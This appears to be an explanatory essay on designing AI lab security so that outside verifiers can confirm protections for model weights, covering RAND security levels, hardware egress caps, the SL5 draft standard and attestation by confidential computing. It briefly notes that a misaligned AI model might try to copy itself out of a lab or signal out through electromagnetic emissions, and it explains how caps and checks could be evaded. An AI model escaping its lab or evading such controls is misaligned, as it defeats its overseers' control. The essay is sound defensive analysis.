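# Designing AI lab security so that outsiders can check the key protections

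## What an outsider can and cannot confirm about a lab's security

Verifiable security means designing an AI lab's defences so that an outside party can confirm they exist without taking the lab's word for it. That outside party, the verifier, may be an auditor, a regulator or another state. The defences usually protect the model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model. Weights are stored in files, which people can copy. Exfiltration means moving data without permission out of the systems meant to hold it. Anyone who exfiltrates a model's weights can run the model on other machines, without the lab's filters, monitoring or usage limits.

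Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for which RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, interviewed about thirty specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government. RAND concentrated on weights partly because stealing them spares a thief the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief then needs only the model's architecture, which may be recoverable from the weights, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the running cost below half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. RAND also concentrated on weights because of their size. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, whereas an engineer can memorise its architecture.

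RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently. It cited a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

Protecting a model's weights does not protect everything a rival might want. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies said in September 2026 that six China-based firms had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. This is good evidence of demand for these models and of a way to copy their capabilities without stealing weights. Know-how is even harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes it as spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and people, with some of it short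 enough to pass on in a brief conversation. Weights are a definite object in a definite place, which makes them the natural starting point for outside checks.

### Who wants to check, and why

Labs have commercial reasons to protect their weights, but Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives two reasons to expect them to spend too little on security. A lab bears only a fraction of the harm that a theft or a planted backdoor could cause, and it falls behind its competitors if it spends heavily on security and they do not. If Nevo is right, people outside the lab bear a risk they cannot measure.

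Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, name users, insurers, investors and policymakers among these outsiders. Some insurers have responded to the uncertainty by excluding AI-related harms from their cover altogether. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes three bodies that could check labs' security in the United States. A regulator could inspect sites and run its own penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in. A federal purchasing programme could require an outside assessment before any agency buys from a lab. An industry consortium could certify its members, though Mitch and colleagues expect its standards to be weaker because strict ones would deter members.

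Other states are the most demanding verifiers. A rival government has little reason to believe a lab's statements, but the lab will want to keep that government's inspectors away from its machines. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* presents trusted verification as a way to lower the risk of an arms race, but acknowledges that a state may see the checks themselves as a threat to the security of its systems. Weight security also affects whether states need an agreement at all. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that cooperation might be unnecessary if export controls on chips and very strong protection of weights preserved the American lead.

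### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 should have everything that SL1 to SL3 require.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Relevant measures that RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Basic access control and logging |
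| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept on servers only, with copies monitored |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can each run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on output rate; confidential computing |
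| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the few most capable states | Complete network isolation of stored weights, except in production use |

A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but the definition of SL5 requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group working with AI labs and government specialists, has since begun writing a standard for it, and wants labs to be able to reach the level by 2028 or 2029. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes the attacker as an effort comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

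When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned SL2 protection for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. SL2 does not cover crime syndicates or insiders, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

A RAND security level is a prediction about which attackers will fail, so a verifier cannot confirm it by inspection. RAND lists measures for each level, but it does not present the lists as a complete standard or a compliance regime, and its specialists disagreed deeply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Whether a lab is at SL4 is therefore a matter of expert judgement. However, a visitor with the right tools can establish facts about equipment, such as whether a cable runs through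 a device that limits its speed.

### Present, working, never breached

Statements about a lab's security tend to conflate three claims that need quite different evidence: that a control is present, that it has worked without interruption, and that no compromise has occurred.

Ordinary auditing already distinguishes between whether controls are in place and whether they work over time. American auditors issue System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports on companies that provide services to others. These reports come in two types, neither of which certifies that nobody broke in. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What is SOC 1?* (2025) explains that a Type 1 report covers the design of controls at one point in time, and a Type 2 report also covers how well they operated over a period, typically six to twelve months. Wolters Kluwer (2022) describes the same two types for SOC 2 reports, which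 cover systems that process users' data.

It is easier to confirm that a protection is present than that it operates continuously. An inspector can find a device, test it and record the date, but somebody can change a setting the next day. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, and warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want automated monitoring between visits. Hardware could supply some of it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors that would remotely report their measurements and confirm that they had not been tampered with. If the device itself can be trusted, it would also give a verifier evidence about the months between inspections.

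The claim that no compromise has occurred covers every route an attacker could have taken, including routes the defenders have never heard of, and the lab itself may not know whether it is true. This limits what better auditing can do. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels by how much the auditor has to accept on trust. At the lowest level, which takes a few weeks and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At the highest, which they judged infeasible in January 2026, several independent teams would make unannounced inspections and destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Those teams could still miss an evasion technique that was new to the people who designed the checks. The scale mostly measures how well an audit holds up against a lab that lies, but a lab that hasn't detected an intruder in its network may honestly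 report that there is none.

A small calculation shows how little a clean inspection can prove. Suppose a verifier puts the chance that someone has compromised a lab at 30%. An inspection would catch one compromise in five and never raises a false alarm. Now imagine 1,000 labs in this position. Intruders have compromised 300 of them, and the inspection exposes 60, which leaves 240 compromised labs with a clean result alongside the 700 sound ones. Of the 940 labs with clean results, 240 are compromised, or about 26%. In general, with a prior chance *p* and a detection rate *d*:

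$$P(\text{compromised} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)} = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7} \approx 0.26$$

The clean inspection has lowered the verifier's estimate of the chance that the lab is compromised from 30% to 26%. A verifier who began at 5% would end at 4%, so two parties who disagreed before the inspection will disagree almost as much afterwards, which is a problem for rival states. A better inspection that caught four compromises in five would lower the 30% to about 8%, but getting it to 1% takes a detection rate of nearly 98%. Ten clean inspections of the original kind would lower it to about 4% if each had an independent chance of detecting a compromise. They are rarely independent, because if an intruder's traces are gone, every inspector will miss them.

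The one-in-five rate is only an illustration, but reports of real intrusions make a low rate believable. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 122 days in the espionage cases investigated in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The median was the same for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Attackers using one backdoor, BRICKSTORM, stayed for nearly 400 days. Many companies keep their logs for 90 days, so the record of how the attacker got in no longer exists by the time anyone looks. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, 34% of victims learned of the intrusion from another organisation and 14% from the attacker, rather than noticing it themselves.

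All of these figures leave out the intrusions that nobody found, so they make defenders look more effective than they are. Many of RAND's specialists with a national security background said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### What makes a control checkable

If a verifier cannot establish that a lab is uncompromised, it is sensible to check something narrower that can be firmly established. A checkable control is a protection that a verifier can confirm is present and working without relying on the lab's word. It must meet three conditions: the verifier can observe it, its presence provides the benefit without depending on anyone's good conduct, and it covers every path it is meant to cover.

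An outside verifier can check a locked door more fully than a staff policy that forbids taking files home. The verifier can try the door's handle, examine the lock and count the keys, and the door then stops anyone without a key, however much they want to get in. The verifier can also read the policy and collect signatures showing that every employee has read it, but can't see whether employees follow it when they have a deadline the next day. The policy is only useful if they do.

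A policy does better than a door on coverage, because it applies, at least on paper, to every file and every exit. Even an excellent lock on one door won't protect a room that has a second, unlocked door. Coverage is where controls that pass the other two tests most often fail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) states that a verification regime is only as robust as its weakest part. RAND makes the same point about model weights, which an attacker can still steal from an otherwise well-defended lab if additional, less secure copies exist. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit that examines a lab's well-built public interface but not the comparatively exposed storage behind it. Such an audit would miss the weakness in the storage even if all its findings were correct.

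A verifier has to know where a model's weights are to judge how well they are protected. RAND lists five settings in which a lab may need to protect a model: training, research, internal use, public service through an online interface, and installation on a customer's own premises. Engineers usually try to shrink the area that needs checking. Thiergart and colleagues propose putting the weights, and every system that reads them directly, into a weight enclave, an isolated zone of the network inside a single building. Training, running and fine-tuning the model would all happen there. A verifier could then check one boundary instead of the whole company, although someone would still have to establish that no copy exists outside it.

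### Outsiders, insiders and insiders together

Whether a control helps also depends on what access the attacker starts with. An outsider must first gain access, perhaps through a software flaw or a stolen password, while a single insider already has some. RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to steal weights includes bribing or extorting an employee and getting a candidate of the attacker's choosing hired. An intruder who takes over an employee's laptop gains whatever access that employee had, so RAND treats measures against insiders as protection against such intruders too.

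Insiders acting together are harder to stop than one acting alone, because many safeguards rely on one employee watching another and fail if the two collude. A state that can get one agent hired at a lab can try to get a second one hired too. Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned AI model as an insider, since it might try to copy itself out of the lab, but their draft does not yet include measures specific to that threat.

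Three protections come closest to passing the tests, and they address different attackers. An egress cap is a hardware-enforced limit on how much data can leave a protected system per unit of time, so even an intruder who controls the software inside would need a long time to extract the weights. Multi-party access requires the approval of at least one other person before anyone can reach or move the weights, which works well against a lone insider but poorly against insiders who conspire. Confidential computing runs software inside a protected area of a processor, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is designed so that the machine's owner and operating system cannot read it. The hardware can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the device and the software it loaded.

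A verifier who accepts that signature relies on a root of trust, usually a key built into the chip. Every later check assumes that this root can be trusted. Residual trust is what a verifier must still take on faith after every available check has passed, and it varies considerably between protections. It is probably smallest for the egress cap, where much of the checking consists of finding the cables and measuring how much data they can carry.

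## The case for capping the data that can leave the weight store

Model weights are so large that defenders can protect them by limiting how fast data can leave the weight store. Most secrets are too small for this to work. An intruder who reaches a dissident's emails or a company's source code can copy them in seconds, so the defenders have to keep the intruder out or notice the break-in almost immediately. Ryan Greenblatt made the case for limiting uploads in 2024 in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published by Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety.

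The servers that run a model for its users send out mostly text, and a page of text is tiny compared with the model's weights, which take up several terabytes. The lab can therefore cap the rate at which data leaves those servers at just enough for the text. An intruder who controls every computer inside still has to send the weights out under that cap. If it is low enough, the weights will be out of date before the intruder has copied them all, even if nobody notices the intrusion.

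Most computer security is a contest of skill, which the most capable states usually win. An egress cap makes skill matter less, because hackers can't use software to make a slow cable carry more data. A thief would have to send someone to the building to carry out a storage drive or drill through a wall, and Greenblatt thinks forcing attackers into physical schemes like these would be a big win. Such schemes expose the people involved to arrest, whereas a hacking team can work from its own country and try again after a failure.

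Greenblatt put the chance at about 25% that a lab could use the scheme, fairly cheaply, to rule out every theft that doesn't get past the data centre's physical security. He thought it about 60% likely that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence even without such a guarantee. He is not a security specialist, and no specialist had reviewed the essay. His main doubt is whether a lab's legitimate traffic is small enough compared with the weights. The cap also wouldn't stop an intruder from running the model on the lab's own machines without the usual monitoring, though he considers that much less harmful than losing the weights.

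The SL5 Task Force has since included a cap in its draft standard, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has started using an early version.

### How long a theft would take

The time *T* that an intruder needs is the size of the weights, *W*, divided by the cap, *C*:

$$T = \frac{W}{C}$$

Copying out a model of 1 terabyte (TB), or 1,000 gigabytes (GB), takes 10 days under a cap of 100 GB a day. Network engineers usually state speeds in bits per second, with eight bits to the byte. A cap of 1 megabit per second lets out 125,000 bytes each second, or about 10.8 GB a day, so copying out the same model takes about 93 days.

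Fast data-centre links can carry data far more quickly, as the first row of the table shows. The last column assumes a 5 TB model because Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* describes the company's model weights as "multi-terabyte".

| Speed of the exit | Data per day | Time to remove 1 TB | Time to remove 5 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 1,080 TB | 80 seconds | 7 minutes |
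| 1 gigabit per second | 10.8 TB | 2.2 hours | 11 hours |
| 9.3 megabits per second | 100 GB | 10 days | 50 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 10.8 GB | 93 days | 463 days |

How long the cap must delay a theft depends on its purpose. Anthropic wants a theft to take longer than the lab needs to detect it. The SL5 draft calls for a cap that works even if nobody ever detects the theft, so *T* has to exceed the period for which the weights are worth stealing. Mandiant's espionage cases went undiscovered for a median of 122 days, which suggests that the two aims require more similar caps than they seem to. At 1 megabit per second, an intruder could take a 1 TB model in about 93 days, if they reached the weights on the first day and could use all the bandwidth the cap allows. To make that theft take 400 days, roughly as long as the BRICKSTORM attackers stayed, the lab would need a cap of 2.5 GB a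 day, or about 0.23 megabits per second.

A lab can easily put the wrong numbers into the formula. *C* has to be the combined capacity of every exit from every place that holds a copy. If a lab keeps the same 1 TB model in three buildings, each with its own cap of 1 megabit per second, a thief inside all three can take a third of the file from each and finish in 31 days. *W* has to be the size of the smallest model worth protecting. At a cap where stealing a 5 TB model takes 463 days, stealing a 100 GB model takes nine, and Greenblatt expects his scheme to work less well, or cost more, for a lab's weaker models. A verifier can measure *C* but will probably have to accept the lab's figure for *W*, and a lab that overstated *W* would make its cap look safer than it is.

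Greenblatt also suggests disrupting a slow theft by regularly reshuffling the order of the neurons in a model's layers. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change the model's answers. But a thief who took one part of the file in January and another in February would hold pieces of two differently ordered models, which don't fit together. To get around this, the thief would have to sort the neurons back into a standard order after every shuffle, which might be hard to do unnoticed, or use much more bandwidth. The more slowly data can leave, the more times the lab can reshuffle before the theft is complete. However, software does the shuffling, so an inspector can't confirm it by looking at a cable, and an intruder with enough control could switch it off.

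### Busy hours and quiet hours

A cap on speed has to leave room for the busiest moment of the day, and a thief can use that room for the rest of it. Suppose a lab's users need 100 GB a day in total, but traffic in the busiest hour runs at four times the daily average. If the lab sets the cap at the average, answers pile up at the peak and users wait. If it sets the cap at the peak, the exit can carry 400 GB a day, and honest traffic fills only a quarter of that. An intruder can use the remaining 300 GB, mostly at night, without delaying anyone's answer. A 1 TB model would be gone in a little over three days. With average traffic *A* and a peak *k* times as high, the time to steal the weights without displacing any honest traffic is:

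$$T = \frac{W}{(k-1)A}$$

A lab could limit the daily total as well as the speed. If the exit allowed bursts at four times the average but closed after 120 GB each day, the intruder could take only 20 GB a day before users started to lose service, and the theft would take 50 days. But the device enforcing this would have to count data, keep time and reset itself every midnight, so an inspector would have more to check than with a slow cable. The lab could instead hold traffic back and release it evenly, which works much better for a researcher's overnight experiment than for a conversation.

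The best way to work within a cap may be to send less data out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest putting any system that needs a lot of data inside the enclave with the weights, so that its traffic doesn't cross the boundary. They would also process a model's output before it leaves, for example by removing its intermediate reasoning or combining many results into one. A model could also send out only the plan of an experiment, for weaker models outside to carry out. Greenblatt would give the lab's researchers their own data centre next to the one with the weights, and limit the data leaving each of them. When a model writes several answers and picks the best, only that answer would leave. Users' questions don't count towards the outbound limit because they travel inwards.

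### The SL5 draft standard

Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard, dated March 2026, turns the idea into requirements. The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. It reprints the text of each control it covers and adds what an AI lab should do beyond it. Thiergart and colleagues started with measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, so that a lab could later move to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Their acknowledgements name security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, with a warning that this does not imply endorsement.

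The draft assumes a lab that is close to automating its own research and gets more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The case for a cap is strongest here, because a model with no public users needs to send out far less data. This situation may not be far off. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos, its top model at the time, and does not plan to release it.

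The design places one boundary inside another. The outer boundary surrounds the SL5 network, which is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. The network can span several sites joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Inside the network are the weight enclaves, each within a single building, and no network connection may join two enclaves directly. Every program must be tested and cryptographically signed before it enters an enclave, so nobody can write and run code interactively there. Experiments that AI models design and run take place in the wider network, outside the enclaves. A thief who got the weights through an enclave's capped exit would still have to get them out of the air-gapped network.

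The cap is control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration". The catalogue requires only that an organisation prevent exfiltration and test its defences at an interval it chooses. The draft adds a hardware-enforced physical limit on the data flowing out of each enclave, low enough to make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales". It also includes traffic analysis and searches for hidden data, but the physical limit is meant to hold even if all of those fail. Thiergart and colleagues explicitly assume that the protected models are substantially larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. A lab for which that isn't true needs other controls.

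The draft doesn't set the limit. It lists bandwidth thresholds among its unresolved questions, since they would depend on the size of the model and the attackers the lab expects. Two labs could therefore both say they follow SC-7(10) when one has a *T* of two weeks and the other a *T* of ten years. A verifier would learn more by asking for *W* and *C* than by asking whether the lab complies.

Some transfers, such as moving a finished model to another site, are too big for the capped exit. The draft requires these to travel on encrypted physical media, which in practice means drives that someone carries. Guards can count the drives and search for them, and a thief can't read a stolen drive without the key. But a single drive can hold the whole model, so these transfers bypass the cap and their protection depends on the people who approve the move and hold the keys.

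The cap would be the greatest burden for labs that train one model at several sites. Usually, each site works on different data and the sites repeatedly exchange gradients, the adjustments each has calculated for the model's weights. A full set of gradients contains about as many numbers as the model itself. For a 1 TB model, a single exchange through a 1-megabit-per-second exit would take about three months, and a training run needs many exchanges. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be infeasible under their rules. They offer one speculative alternative, in which sites train by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and swap gradients once a day by courier. A courier carrying 1 TB a day moves as much data as a link of about 93 megabits per second, but the sites would have to work for a whole day between updates. The Task Force has asked for evidence on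 whether encrypted long-distance links could be made safe enough to replace the courier.

### A setting or a slow cable

An administrator can limit the speed of a connection on any modern router or cloud service, but the limit is a configuration setting that anyone with administrator rights can change. An intruder who has taken over the network has those rights. The lab has them too, and could raise the limit for a legitimate reason, such as a product launch. Rules enforced this way also tend to accumulate exceptions. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to be done on the company's security programme as a whole.

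The alternative is a link that cannot go faster. The old 10-megabit Ethernet standard is a convenient example because 10 megabits per second comes to 108 GB a day, close to the 100 GB case above. Many modern network ports can run at that speed, but software sets the speed and can raise it back to a gigabit per second, which is a hundred times faster. If a port's circuits support only 10 megabits, somebody has to go to the building and replace a part to speed it up.

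SC-7(10) calls for a physical limit, while Greenblatt wants both a physical limit and monitoring. The outgoing cables should only be able to carry data at a limited rate, so that copying the weights would take a long time even if every monitor failed. Optical splitters would also send a copy of the outgoing signal to several separate monitors, some made by unusual manufacturing processes in case normally made monitors contain backdoors. The monitors could be very simple machines with no internet connection and a display for staff to read.

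A purpose-built rate limiter falls somewhere between a setting and a slow cable. It is a physical box, but it probably runs firmware (software built into the device), which someone may be able to update. How much a verifier can rely on it therefore depends partly on who supplied it.

Physical limits are convincing because they are hard to change, but this also makes them inconvenient. A lab has to guess its peak traffic in advance. If traffic doubles, the lab must install a second link, which halves *T*, and explain the change to the verifier. The lab could raise a software limit in a minute without anyone outside knowing.

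### What an inspector would look at

An inspector can check a physical cap without seeing the weights, the lab's code or its users' data, which is a considerable advantage when the inspector works for a rival state. Greenblatt's sketch of a secure data centre and the SL5 draft give a fair idea of what an inspection would involve.

The inspector would first walk the enclave's boundary and account for everything that passes through it, including data cables, power lines and pipes, because one overlooked 100-gigabit fibre could carry out a 1 TB model in 80 seconds. Greenblatt proposes a building with a single entrance for people, electricity and data, and thick concrete everywhere else. The inspector could then examine one opening closely instead of searching the whole perimeter. Data can also leave by radio, so Thiergart and colleagues ban wireless equipment. They note that an advanced model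 might still be able to send messages by varying its hardware's electromagnetic emissions, and they require shielded racks that weaken such signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

At the opening, the inspector would identify the limiting device by make and serial number, and preferably open it or compare it with an identical unit bought elsewhere, to find out whether the limit comes from a component or from a setting. The formula should use the highest speed the hardware can carry, whatever its current setting. If a port is rated at 1 gigabit per second but set to 1 megabit per second, using the rated speed reduces *T* for a 1 TB model from 93 days to about two hours.

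Numbered seals on the device's case and cable joints would help detect tampering between visits. The inspector photographs the seals and checks on the next visit whether any have been broken or replaced, which would show that somebody has been inside. Seals make tampering riskier to attempt, though they don't prevent it and a skilled opponent may be able to forge one.

Finally, the inspector would test the cap by sending a file out of the enclave as fast as the equipment allows. At 1 megabit per second, a 1 GB file should take 8,000 seconds, or about two and a quarter hours. If it arrives in ten minutes, the link is faster than the lab said. The file should contain random data, because compression in transit could make the timing of ordinary data misleading. If there are several exits, the inspector should load them all at once and add up their rates. During the test, the lab's staff should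 also try to beat the limit with full administrator rights, as an intruder would. SP 800-53 includes periodic exfiltration tests under SC-7(10), so a lab following the draft would already be running something similar.

Much of this is easiest to do before the weights arrive. Greenblatt points out that people can move freely in and out of a new data centre until training starts. Inspectors from another country could trace every cable while the building holds nothing secret, and later visits would only need to confirm that nothing had changed. A device designed to speed up on a secret signal could still pass all these checks.

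### What Anthropic has deployed

Anthropic announced its egress controls, which limit outgoing data, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It said it had introduced more than 100 security controls, many of them established practice elsewhere, and singled out the egress limits as more specific to protecting weights. It called these limits "preliminary" and aimed to lower them over time until even an attacker who had otherwise seriously compromised its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before anyone noticed.

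Anthropic's security team made a broader case for the controls than Greenblatt did. To limit outgoing data, a lab first has to find out what is leaving and why, and Anthropic reported that doing this had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. A limit also makes theft easier to notice, because unusual bandwidth use can trigger a block. The company also saw the limits as preparation in case it has to move its weights to air-gapped networks. These benefits are plausible, and an imperfect cap would bring some of them, but the company gave no measurements to support them.

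The February 2026 risk report lists egress controls first among ten notable measures. Anthropic describes them as "network-level restrictions" that make a large theft slower and easier to detect, which is a more modest claim than making it infeasible. The description doesn't give a rate or specify whether hardware enforces it, so an outsider can't work out *T*. The protections as a whole are meant to protect against criminals, activists, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. Anthropic says that stopping the most capable states would take more investment in security than it has made so far.

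A second risk report followed in August. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page report, finds that it still lists egress limits among ten controls and still treats the same attackers as out of scope. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without saying which six, so the public can't tell whether the egress limits have known weaknesses. Anthropic has sensible reasons to hide weaknesses from thieves, but outsiders are left with little more than its word that the control exists. rud.is reports that the company also expects protecting the weights to get harder. It is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and it expects weight theft to become more tempting as it closes off other ways of extracting its models' abilities.

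Anthropic's view of full isolation shifted during 2026. In May, it wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, that after early discussions it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, and it planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments "in the near future". It had not given physical security the same attention, and it added the physical security of its data centres to its goals for July 2027.

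## The case for attestation by confidential-computing hardware

An inspector who has measured every cable leaving a weight enclave knows how fast the weights could leave, but not which programs are reading them. To find out, the inspector would ordinarily have to log in to the lab's machines, which no lab would want a rival state to do, or believe what the lab's staff report. Attestation avoids both because the processor signs a statement of which software it has loaded, and a verifier in another country can check the signature.

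Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, compare the idea to the odometer, which let used-car sellers prove how far their cars had travelled. They want labs to be able to prove that a model passed a safety evaluation, or how much computing power went into training it, without handing over the model. They also expect the same hardware to help prevent weight theft. Much of this would need new equipment, including a second processor beside each AI chip and a case that wipes its secrets if anyone tampers with it. They propose a three-year research programme costing about $30 million.

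Cloud companies already rent out machines that can prove that a genuine chip is running a particular program. Researchers with physical access to these machines have faked such proofs, so the benefits of attestation described here depend on the hardware working as intended.

### How a machine proves what it is running

The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip at the factory as the root of trust for attestation. The chip uses this secret to sign statements, and the manufacturer issues a certificate that lets anyone check the signatures. Each chip has its own secret, so a signature can also identify the device, and a verifier can keep a list of the machines allowed to hold the weights.

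When the machine starts, it measures its software by computing a cryptographic hash of each piece. A hash is a short number that serves as a fingerprint for a file. The SHA-384 method, for example, turns a file of any size into 96 characters. Changing one letter of the program changes the whole hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second program with the same one. In a typical design, the hardware measures the first piece of software before running it, and each piece then measures the next. The results go into a register that software can add to but can't overwrite:

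$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \parallel H(\text{next piece}))$$

Here *H* is the hash function and the bars mean joining two values end to end. The final value depends on every piece and the order in which they loaded. Malicious software that starts late can't remove the evidence that it loaded, because it can only advance the register to another unpredictable value.

The verifier now sends a challenge, a random number called a nonce that nobody has used before. Without it, a lab could save a good report on Monday and send it again on Friday after replacing the software. The chip signs the measurement and the nonce together. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the result as

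$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{sk}(H(\text{code}), \text{nonce})$$

where *sk* is the chip's secret signing key. The verifier checks the signature *σ* against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the nonce is the right one, and compares the measurement with a list of approved values. It should also check that the manufacturer hasn't withdrawn its approval of the chip's firmware, as it might after someone finds a flaw.

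A compromised machine could still cheat by forwarding the challenge to an honest machine and passing back the honest machine's report. The report would be accurate about the honest machine, but a verifier that relied on it to send a secret could end up sending that secret to the compromised one. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) therefore requires the sender to confirm that the recipient is the environment the report describes. Usually, the protected area generates a fresh key pair and puts the public key in the signed report. The sender encrypts the secret with that key, and only the protected area that produced the report can decrypt it.

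### Releasing the key to the weights

Attestation helps protect the weights only if a machine must pass it before it can decrypt them; otherwise, it just produces information. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, shows how this could work for a model answering users' requests.

The lab encrypts the weights and keeps them in ordinary storage. A separate key management service holds the decryption key. When a server needs the model, the program in its TEE sends the service a signed attestation containing a fresh public key. The service checks the attestation, encrypts the decryption key with that public key and sends it back. The TEE can then decrypt the weights in its own memory. An intruder who copies the storage gets only encrypted data, and so does an administrator with full control of the server's operating system. The intruder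 might keep the encrypted copy, hoping to get the key later, so the lab still has a reason to guard the storage.

The key service becomes the obvious target. If it is an ordinary cloud service, somebody who takes over the lab's administrator account can edit the access policy and give themselves the key without breaking into a TEE. The lab could instead run the service on its own server, but would have to build it securely and get the attestation checks right. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also consider putting the key service inside a TEE, so that the key never exists outside protected hardware. They read RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively demanding this. RAND also wants the TEE to resist physical attacks and the lab to specify, audit and sign its code in advance.

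Putting the key service in a TEE would help an outside verifier too. The verifier could challenge the key service just as it challenges the servers, and find out which release rule the service is running. With an ordinary cloud service, the verifier would have to trust the lab's account of who can edit that rule. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest logging every use of the key and, for especially dangerous models, keeping the service offline except when a server has to load the weights. A lab could also split control of the key among several people.

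### Joining the processor and the GPU

Large models run mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are separate from a server's central processor (CPU). If only the CPU had a protected area, the weights would have to travel to the GPU unencrypted, and whoever controlled the server could read them on the way.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how current hardware closes this gap. On the CPU, an Intel technology called TDX encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on the server, so the server's own operating system can't read it. The GPU starts in a confidential mode, and its connections to the CPU and to other GPUs are encrypted. A remote verifier receives two reports, one signed by the Intel hardware and one by the NVIDIA hardware. The GPU releases the keys for the encrypted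 session only after both reports pass.

A paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes other arrangements. In one, only the GPU can obtain the key, and the CPU passes along encrypted data that it can't read, which leaves less software to check. If the GPU has no confidential features, the lab can reserve it for the CPU's protected area, but the weights then travel between the two chips unencrypted. The paper acknowledges that this approach "is not airtight".

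Confidential computing now slows AI workloads only slightly, at least on a single server. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the result, but they made a careful comparison, running the same models on the same server of eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs with the protection on and then off. Protection reduced the speed of answering requests by about 1 to 3% in a well-configured system and by 30 to 40% in some badly configured ones. Training speed fell by 10 to 13%, because GPUs spend more of their time exchanging encrypted data during training. They did not measure traffic between servers, which matters for large training runs, and they assumed the hardware was secure.

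Confidential mode also disables the detailed profiling tools that engineers use to find out why a program is slow, because the same measurements could reveal what is in the protected memory. For a lab that constantly tunes its software, this would be a bigger drawback than losing 2% of its speed.

### What an outsider learns about the weights

By challenging the key service and every server that runs the model, a verifier can confirm that the service gives the key only to listed devices running an approved program, and that those devices are running that program now. If the program has no function for exporting weights, an administrator can't order it to export them. The verifier can establish this without seeing the weights or any user's messages, and without trusting the lab's staff to be honest.

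An outside verifier can also repeat the check as often as it wants. Challenging every server each hour would limit how long configuration drift could go unnoticed. If the lab restarted a server with altered software, the server would fail its next challenge and the key service would withhold the key. This is a clear advantage over a slow cable, which somebody has to check in person.

The measurement at start-up doesn't cover software that the machine loads later. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes a Linux feature that can fill this gap. It records the hash of each program or file as the machine opens it, in a log that the hardware's registers protect. The verifier then has to judge a long and changing list instead of one value. A simpler solution is to prevent the machine from loading anything new after start-up.

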